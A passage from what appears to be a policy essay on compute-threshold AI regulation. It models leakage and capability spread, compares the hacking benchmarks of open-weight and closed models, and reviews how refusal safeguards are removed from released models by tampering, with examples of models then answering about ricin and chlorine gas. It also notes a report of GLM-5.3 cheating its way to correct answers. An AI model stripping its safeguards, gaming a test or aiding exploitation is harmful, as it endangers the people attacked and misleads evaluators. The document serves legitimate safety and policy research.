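|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2x to 6x | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| *The Price of Progress* (from running costs) | About 3x | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6x (1x to 50x) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | About 10x (2x to 50x) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI | About 60x | 7 months |

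These figures partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models to isolate the effect of a developer's own training run. A regulator worried about uncovered actors should include them, because distillation can save a great deal of computation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training computation. The same saving on a 10^26 FLOP model would reduce the requirement to about 3×10^24 FLOP in one step, though a small language model from years ago may not be a good guide to frontier models.

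The higher estimates are therefore probably closer to what matters for a threshold, even if 60x itself is too high. But distillation only works if a more capable model already exists and the follower can query it. A covered developer can hinder distillation by watching for suspicious customers, but it can do very little about a better training method that somebody else has published.

Erosion may also be slower for small actors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the move to the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times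 as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3×10^16.

If that pattern holds, a developer just below a 10^25 FLOP threshold gets most of the benefit of recent progress, but someone with a single gaming computer gets much less. The yearly rates in the table would then be a poor guide to when individuals could train a dangerous model. But the evidence is limited, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23.

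Progress is also less smooth than a yearly rate suggests. In the conference version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) note that algorithmic improvements usually arrive as separate innovations. A threshold could therefore hold for eighteen months and then fail within weeks, and an official relying on the average rate of progress over the past few years would not predict the failure.

A regulator could lower the threshold as the compute requirement falls. At 3x a year, it would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds annually, bringing in more and smaller developers each time. If the threshold stayed fixed, it would fall behind the frontier, where training runs have grown 5x a year since 2020. On that trend, a threshold set at the frontier would be a twenty-fifth of the frontier two years later. It would then cover many developers far behind the frontier, while the capability that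 first justified it might already be available below it. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become infeasible if a single consumer GPU is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Training computation can also become a worse measure of danger even if the requirement does not fall. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that developers increasingly get better results from "reasoning", in which a model does more computation when it is used. Neither p = f_a(f_h(i)) nor a training threshold counts that computation.

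### Harms that add up and harms that need only one release

How much an uncovered actor matters also depends on how individual actions combine into harm. Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. They traditionally assumed that the total is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. The total equals the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule and the largest under the best-shot rule.

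Many harms from AI add up in the ordinary way. If criminals use AI to write scam messages, the total damage is roughly the number of messages multiplied by the average loss from each. Covering the developers whose models write most of them reduces the damage more or less in proportion, less any leakage. Written as a formula, leakage is:

L = (increase among uncovered actors) / (reduction among covered actors)

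If covered actors cut 100 units of harmful activity and uncovered actors add 30 because of the rule, leakage is 30 percent and the net reduction is 70 units. More generally, if covered actors account for a share s of the harm and the rule cuts their part by a fraction e, total harm falls by a fraction se(1 − L), where L is the leakage rate. With s = 80 percent, e = 50 percent and L = 30 percent, total harm falls by 28 percent, which would be a worthwhile result for most crime policies.

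This assumes that a unit of activity does equal harm wherever it happens. If the scammers who switch supplier move to models without safeguards and become twice as effective, the 30 extra units do as much damage as 60 did before, and the net reduction is only 40. Leakage above 50 percent would then make the rule counterproductive.

Other hazards need only one release. If a model can give real help with a biological weapon, and anyone can download it, it hardly matters how many other developers kept theirs closed. Protection here follows the weakest-link rule, X = min(x_i), where x_i is individual i's contribution (Hirshleifer 1985, a correction to the original paper). If many landowners each build a section of a sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest one. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* describes contributions in such cases as complements rather than substitutes, so extra height in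 one section can't make up for a gap in another.

To see what this does to partial coverage, suppose that every capable developer has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing the dangerous model, and that a rule cuts the chance to 1 percent for five covered developers. With n uncovered developers, the chance of at least one release after the rule is:

P = 1 − 0.99^5 × 0.9^n

| Capable uncovered developers | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule |
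|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 46.9% | 14.4% |
| 5 | 65.1% | 43.8% |
| 20 | 92.8% | 88.4% |

The rule is equally strict in every row, but its effect depends on how many developers are uncovered. With twenty uncovered, even perfect compliance by the covered five would leave a risk of 87.8 percent, so tightening their duties would barely reduce it. Extending the rule to fifteen of the twenty would reduce the risk to about 52 percent, which is a large improvement but still a bad result if the hazard is a pandemic.

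The access effect means n grows over time. When a capability is new, all the developers who have it may be covered, as in the first row, and the rule is very valuable. As uncovered developers catch up, the rule's effect on the total shrinks. If the 10 percent and 1 percent figures are yearly chances, spread evenly through the year, the rule raises the average time to the first release from about 1.6 years to 6.4 years with one uncovered developer, but only from about 4.6 months to 5.6 months with twenty.

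Real developers do not make these decisions independently or with equal probability. Some publish every model as a business strategy, and one such developer is enough to bring the risk close to 100 percent. But twenty developers might all follow one government's policy. If there were a 10 percent chance that the government let them all publish, and otherwise none did, they would count as a single uncovered actor and the risk under the rule would again be 14.4 percent. An agreement with that government could then achieve much more than one would expect from the number of developers.

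Hirshleifer also found that people, who usually contribute too little to a public good when left to themselves, fall short by less under the weakest-link rule. Anyone who skimps on his section of the sea wall lowers the protection of his own house too, so he has a reason to match his neighbours. An uncovered AI developer has a similar reason to match others' precautions only if he believes in the danger and expects to suffer from it. By the same logic, covered developers may see little point in expensive precautions if they expect somebody else to publish an equivalent model.

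Defence sometimes follows the best-shot rule, which makes a policy centred on large developers more promising. If one leading laboratory finds a serious flaw in a widely used program and the program's maker fixes it, every user can get the fix. But each hospital and water company still has to install it, and an attacker can look for those that haven't.

Many hazards combine these patterns. A single release can give criminals a capable hacking model, but the damage then adds up over thousands of separate attacks. Even if a rule on developers failed completely to prevent the release, better-defended networks or rules on hosting companies could still reduce the harm in proportion to how many attacks they cover.

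### The epidemic threshold and network hubs

Epidemiologists have long known that a vaccination programme can stop a disease without reaching everybody. They use R0 for the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody has protection. If a measure covers a share c of the population and reduces their onward transmission by a fraction e, each case infects an average of R0(1 − ce) others. The outbreak dies out if:

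R0(1 − ce) < 1

For AI, a case could be an actor who has a dangerous capability, and a transmission could be that actor passing it to someone else by sharing weights, selling access that allows distillation or explaining an unpublished method. If R0 is 3 and a rule is 80 percent effective, it must cover more than 83 percent of actors to contain the spread. If the rule is only 60 percent effective, the formula gives a required coverage of 111 percent, so the rule would fail even if it bound everyone. The same is true at this R0 of any rule that prevents less than two-thirds of transmissions.

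A rule that falls short of the threshold can still slow the spread. With R0 = 3, e = 80 percent and half of all actors covered, each case leads to 1.8 others. One original case then leads to about 19 new ones in the fifth round of transmission, compared with 243 without the rule. The capability still reaches everyone eventually, but defenders have longer to prepare.

The simple formula treats all actors as equally connected, which is rarely true. *Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) models networks in which a few members have far more contacts than the rest. In this model, an infection keeps spreading if λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is greater than 1. Here k is a member's number of contacts, the angle brackets mean averages over the network, and λ is how readily the infection passes along a contact relative to how fast carriers recover. Because k is squared, a few hubs (members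 with very many contacts) can largely determine whether the infection keeps spreading.

In models of networks where some people have far more contacts than others, immunising people at random works very badly. If the network is large enough and contacts are sufficiently uneven, almost everyone would need protection. Immunising the people with the most contacts first works much better, and a small number of them can be enough to contain the disease.

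In a hypothetical network of 1,000 actors, ten have 200 contacts each and the other 990 have two each, with the contacts otherwise random. If λ = 0.05, λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is about 5, so the capability spreads. A regulator who picked actors at random would have to protect about 80 percent of them completely to stop the spread. Protecting only the ten hubs, 1 percent of the actors, would lower λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ to about 0.07, far below the threshold.

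Hub immunisation is the best formal case for binding only a few large actors, because it shows that low coverage can be enough if the rule covers the actors who pass the capability to the most others. Current laws instead choose developers by training computation and revenue. A closed laboratory that monitors its customers may have billions in revenue and pass on very little, while a smaller developer that publishes its weights could be a much bigger hub. So could a public library such as Hugging Face, which the main duties in those laws do not reach. Hub immunisation therefore supports rules on large actors in general more than it supports the thresholds legislators have chosen.

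The analogy with disease also fails once a developer publishes a model. A disease spreads from person to person, so blocking one transmission also protects the people who would have been infected further along the chain. A hundred thousand people can download a published model directly from one web page, so blocking transmission between them would not contain it.

Copies also do not recover as infected members do in the physicists' formal model, where λ measures spread relative to recovery. If carriers never recover, λ has no upper limit, and the capability eventually reaches everyone who has an unprotected link to a carrier. Recovery would mean deleting every copy, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem even for a model that never left its developer, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines. If a developer has shared the weights with only a small group,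 the authorities may be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but confirming that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

Uncovered actors can also develop the capability independently. Suppose five a year do this through cheaper training, and each case leads to an average of 0.5 others. Under the epidemic formula, every chain of transmission dies out, but new chains keep starting, so the total settles at 5/(1 − 0.5), or ten new cases a year. Controlling transmission alone could not bring that total below five.

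The epidemic threshold is therefore most useful before publication, while a capability still spreads through contact between particular people and organisations. Theft, distillation through a monitored service and employees changing jobs all fit this model reasonably well. A covered developer can influence all three, which is a good reason to include security duties in rules on large developers.

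### Conditions for failure

Taken together, these models suggest that partial coverage is likely to fail when the following conditions hold:

1. Many uncovered actors are capable of causing the harm, and one release is enough. If harm adds up instead, their share of it matters more than their number.
2. Copying is cheap. An uncovered actor who can download, steal or distil a model doesn't have to wait for training costs to fall, so his small budget no longer holds him back.
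3. Release is irreversible. A regulator who discovers the danger afterwards can then only limit how people use the model. Barnett rates both algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.
4. Users can easily substitute uncovered suppliers for covered ones. Leakage then cancels part of the reduction, or more than all of it if the new suppliers have weaker safeguards.
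5. Defences take longer to put in place than uncovered actors take to catch up.

The first four can all be true of a capability that does little damage because defenders prepared in time. Suppose a frontier model can find a class of software flaw, and an equivalent model without safeguards becomes available four months later. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, a quarter will be left when attackers get the model. If halving takes six months, 63 percent will be left. If no defence exists against a capability, such as the design of an incurable toxin, even a lag of several years might only postpone the harm.

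## Measurements of how long other developers take to catch up

Whether defenders can repair enough software in time depends on how long uncovered developers take to match the best closed models. Researchers estimate this lag by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and seven months, but they cover different abilities and don't all use the same end point for the lag.

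### How to count the months

The usual way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to take its score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and subtract the release dates. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

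By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and Fable 5.1 was a month older. The lag at an open-weight model's release is the time it took to catch up, and measuring it later adds the time since that release.

The method only works for levels that an open-weight model has already reached. Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best score for a closed model to 368 by December, and nobody can yet know how long open-weight developers will take to match it. If the hardest advances take longest to copy, attackers will have to wait longer, and defenders will have more time, than past lags suggest.

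Open-weight models are a convenient stand-in for uncovered actors because anyone can test them, but large companies publish weights too. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's index is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December with a lag of 175 days. A criminal group or an intelligence agency that trained a good hacking model would be unlikely to publish it, so some uncovered actors may have a capability well before it appears in an open-weight model. The lag is also a poor measure of when a small firm could train such a model itself, since downloading one is much easier.

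### Tests of hacking ability

AISI's 70 short tasks span four levels of difficulty. A person with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest call for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2's four-month lag held at all four levels, so it didn't come from doing well only on the easy tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

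The longer test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, which left it a little under seven months behind the frontier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. AISI gives this test less weight because there are fewer networks than short tasks to test models on. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

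In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. On the same network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for 41 recent vulnerabilities in part of Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

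But K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had done this before, the best in six or seven runs out of ten. With only ten runs, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and released it only to selected defenders. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which was much better at exploits than GLM-5.2. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 fully hijacked the target program in 4 of 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, while GLM-5.2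 and Opus 4.6 never did.

Anthropic ran these tests itself on a competitor that gives its product away, so some caution is reasonable. But other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong. Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking abilities, gave it 13 multistage attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That would put GLM-5.3 at most about eight months behind them.

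Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this without human help for six recent Firefox releases in an offline test. The model built webpages that could read a visitor's files and send them to the attacker (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The same approach failed against Chrome.

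Two other estimates of the lag use a scale of hacking ability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates each model by how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes with 50% success, and finds Zhipu's earlier GLM-5 to be 5.7 months behind. Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about building exploits. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on it, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Barry's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag comes from this comparison. The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

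### General capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind closed models in general capability. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. It compared those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same gap can therefore be measured as four months or more than eight, depending on whether one counts the time since a closed model first matched the open-weight model or the time OpenAI took to improve by 8 points.

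The scores behind these averages are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November, so by these scores K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Epoch AI's range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. The lag is probably less uncertain than this range suggests, because some errors would move all the scores up or down together.

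A model's lag can also vary widely by subject, so a single benchmark can wrongly suggest that a developer has caught up. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93.1 percent on one mathematics benchmark, slightly above GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5 and 46.9 percent for Claude Opus 4, which was by then more than five months old.

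### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Comparison | Lag | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months | Open model's release |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on the 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months | Open model's release |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5, by length of hacking task | 5.7 months | Not stated |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on a combined hacking index | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
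| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general capability | 4 months | Average, January to May 2026 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability | 64 days | Open model's release |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general capability | 175 days | Open model's release |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of end date. The first closed models to score above GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index came out in April. The lag is about six months if measured to October, when Epoch AI published the comparison, and about four if measured to GLM-5.3's release in August. AISI also found a lag of about four months for GLM-5.2 on its short tasks.

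The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Laboratories use their models internally before releasing them, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If so, open-weight models take longer to catch up than these figures suggest. Some defenders, but not the public, had Mythos Preview in April. Raschka's method would ignore it, but a measurement of how much time defenders had should start in April.

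A bigger technical problem is how many tokens each model may use. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks of about 3.1 hours half the time, and that this rose to 10.5 hours when the model was given 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. Since task length has doubled every 5.7 months in recent years, the extra budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. A comparison that gave one side a tighter limit could produce almost any lag. AISI checked this for its short tasks and found that the closest closed models were the same when it allowed 50 million tokens on a larger set of 96 tasks.

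Testers may also get less out of open-weight models than a determined attacker would. AISI did not specially optimise its setup for them and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. On Chrome, for example, Lee's fully automated test failed, but Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers got the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to build an exploit from two publicly known flaws with only 20 minutes of human attention. The two tests used different flaws, so the human help may not explain all of the difference.

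Some developers may tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the lag look too short. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects this of Kimi K3, whose strong scores he found somewhat brittle. K3's results would fit that suspicion, since the model was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index but far behind on the government hacking tests. According to Lawfare, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, likewise competed well on structured security tasks with closed models one or two months older but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

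Models can also find flaws by drawing on code memorized from training. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws that researchers had deliberately put into open-source code. Help Net Security reports that memorized code helped in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs examined. Closed models also use memorized code, so this doesn't necessarily distort the lag, but it makes both kinds of model look better at discovering new flaws than they are. The problem affects the Firefox result less because the fixes were recent.

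Most of these estimates depend on one or two models. AISI's published lags come from GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and Barry's comes from GLM-5.3. CAISI had to estimate K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Raschka's lags at release include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3, and show no obvious trend.

These figures do not form a single trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7, while Epoch AI found that the lag in general capability had grown slightly, from three months to four. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the general gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. Combining AISI's 10 months for 2025 with Raschka's 64 days would suggest a steep fall that none of these researchers measured. I think that four to seven months is a fair range for the lag in hacking,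 and that the evidence is too thin to say whether it is still shrinking.

### The hardware and money needed to run these models

Few people could run the largest open-weight models at home. Clark reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. Holding them would take more than 40 top gaming cards with about 32 gigabytes of memory each, or 18 data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. In practice, running the model would take perhaps 24 of those GPUs. If they rent for $3 an hour each, a private copy of K3 would cost $72 an hour, or less than $600 for an eight-hour job. A ransomware gang could easily afford that, although it would be too expensive for a teenager with a casual interest.

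Paying a hosting company by the token is cheaper still, though the company can see what its customers are doing. At advertised prices, a full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker cares more about cost. For the price of one Opus run, they could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, which might make up for some of that model's weakness if failed attempts didn't alert anyone.

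Vals, another testing company, found a similar difference in price on two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent of the objectives at $2 to $3 per attempt, and a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81 percent at $17 to $46, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The OpenAI model had a larger lead on the harder network, where it achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21.

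Working exploits are also cheap by the standards of professional hacking. Lee found that GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each. According to Kumari, the Chrome exploit took GLM-5.3-Flash eight hours and cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, not counting the researcher's time.

Small models that run on a single computer are further behind. In Epoch AI's table, the hosted version of Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 144.9 in February 2026. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142.0 a year before Qwen, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months before Qwen. In this one example, frontier performance reaches a home computer after about 10 to 12 months. The real delay could be longer, because compression may make the model worse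 and the hosted version may be better than the downloadable one.

This estimate is for general capability, and the lag on hacking could be quite different. A model's size is only a rough guide to its hacking ability. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model with at most 120 billion parameters, scored 49.5 percent on Cybench, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 40.0 percent. On CAISI's other hacking benchmark, K2 Thinking scored higher, 50.5 percent to 42.2 percent.

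If small models trail the largest open-weight models by about half a year, most people who want the strongest published capabilities during that time have to rent computers. Rules on hosting and cloud companies can therefore still reach them.

### Danger, misuse and the next jump

A lag compares two models and doesn't measure how dangerous either one is. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models in July, but CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody gave it initial access. The danger to a clinic with such a network doesn't depend on whether better hacking models exist elsewhere. It could increase even while the lag grew, if open-weight models improved quickly and closed ones improved faster.

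A model that succeeds in a test may also fail against a real target. The simulated network has a deliberate route to the goal, no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms. These differences make the absolute results look worse for defenders than they should. They may also affect the lag if newer closed models are better at avoiding detection, but nobody has measured that on this network.

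None of these studies measures misuse either. Criminals may prefer tools they already know, or may not have noticed that a new model is good. Kimi K2 Thinking was more capable than DeepSeek-R1, but it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads one month after release, according to CAISI. Download counts don't show how people use a model, though, and a capable criminal group needs only one copy to misuse it.

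It is especially hard to predict how quickly other developers will copy the next large advance. AISI warned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag might not apply to the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to matching it on ExploitBench after about four months, although one might have expected open-weight developers to need a year to match it. GLM-5.3 remained 5 points behind on Epoch AI's broader index.

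That is one case, and the next may go differently if Chinese developers have less access to chips or to other companies' outputs. In December 2026, AISI reported on a harder simulated network, with better security and no planted route for the attacker. GPT-6 Astra took control of the protected part in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A configuration mistake made the attack easier than AISI had intended, and again there were no human defenders. Help Net Security mentions no attempt by an open-weight model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so if no open-weight model can yet do the same, the lag on this test is at least three months.

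## Tests of whether safeguards survive an open release

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 would worry defenders less if they reliably refused to help attackers. A law can require a developer to add safeguards before it publishes a model, but the developer can't control the copies after that. Whether the safeguards still protect anyone depends largely on whether they are part of the weights.

Several of the most useful safeguards don't survive an open release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban accounts, withdraw the model, or screen every conversation with classifiers (separate programs that flag dangerous requests or answers). A hosting company can still screen the copies it serves, but customers can avoid this by finding another host or by renting GPUs and running the model themselves. Publishing a safer second version doesn't help much, because people can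 keep using the first.

Other safeguards come with every downloaded copy, at least until someone alters it. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Some also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it.

### Refusals in recent open-weight models

AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its 2026 tests of open-weight models' hacking abilities. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually one that involved working out how a finished program functions, but it complied when AISI persisted.

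Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks in a joint British and American evaluation, according to CAISI. The two institutes published this result on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to the trade publication Forkast. The safeguards were therefore already failing to block these requests before the public could download and alter the model. Moonshot may not have tried hard to make K3 refuse them, since a defender testing his own network asks for much the same help as an attacker.

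We can't use this evaluation to judge how much better the safeguards on closed models are. The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full capabilities.

Researchers from several universities and AI safety programmes reportedly found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, refused dangerous requests less often than closed models of similar ability. One tester then cut the model's refusal rate from 100 percent to 5 percent in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing, and the model kept its core abilities. These details come from *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written news summary, so they are much weaker evidence than AISI's account of its own tests.

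In a test with the AI security company Alice, Financial Times journalists used a free, automated tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about using chlorine gas against a crowd and wrote code to steal credit card details. Google told the newspaper that this kind of alteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, carried by The Irish Times, 2026).

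A pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism likewise found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models altered in this way, according to CTC West Point, a terrorism research centre. But the newspaper's test doesn't establish whether the altered models' answers could have helped anyone do something they couldn't otherwise have done. The toxicity of ricin, for example, is in the medical literature.

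### Attempts to make refusals permanent

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying many settings of each to find the most damaging. Testing this many models makes the results less likely to reflect a few unusually weak ones than a test of two or three would. The benchmark scored each altered model's responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

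An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because an attack can make a model willing to answer anything but less able to answer well. When the researchers dropped this condition, one model's general score fell from 59 percent to 18 percent. That model scored very high on the harmfulness scale but would probably have been of little use to a criminal.

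Even with the condition, each of the 21 models was vulnerable to at least one attack. Each model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74, and for ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters it was between 0.86 and 0.90. One of these, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 0.64 before any tampering. Further training on entirely harmless material also weakened refusals, so a business could accidentally remove some of a model's protection while adapting it to its own products.

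Five of the 21 models were experimental versions of a single Llama model, which other researchers had trained to resist attack, although the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models. All 21 were small, with no more than about 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters and found them about as easy to alter, but the largest open-weight models are many times bigger than those.

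The five experimental versions show how well tamper-resistant training works, which aims to make a model's refusals hard to undo later. One method, called TAR, simulates attacks during training. It lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general score from about 0.45 to 0.18. About 0.08 of that 0.27 drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Few developers would accept that loss for such a small gain in safety.

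Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while leaving the model useful. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' general scores below 0.10 and still failed to prevent most harmful responses.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack. After tuning, one called Booster reduced the harmfulness score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. This might protect a business whose training data contained a little harmful material by mistake. It would not stop someone trying to remove the refusals, because the tuned defences failed again when the researchers restored the attack to full strength.

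There is also reason to distrust good results from a defence's inventors. Researchers measure durability in training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly using a small batch of examples. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have broken the best defences in only several hundred.

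### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

*TamperBench* tested only whether models would keep refusing harmful requests. A developer can instead try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 10 percent of the documents. Filtering needed less than 1 percent of the computation used in training.

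O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The original multiple-choice test was poor because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. They removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a second format in which the model never saw the options together. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

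The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models' scores stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training had withstood. Training on unrelated text, which quickly undid one of those other methods, did not supply the missing knowledge either.

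This is the best evidence that a duty on the original developer can still protect people after release. Only that developer can filter the data, because filtering has to happen before training, and the effect remains in every copy.

It is less certain how much protection the safeguard gives. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps, the length of their longest attacks, is not a lot. Those attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 an hour each. They used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used to train the model. Someone who modified a model this way would be far below the threshold at which the EU normally treats a modifier as a provider, which is one-third of the original computation.

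They expect suitable data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. The roughly 24,000 documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, including its tests, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect than a harmless substitute. That difficulty might well deter a hobbyist but would not deter a government weapons programme, though such a programme would also have less need of the model.

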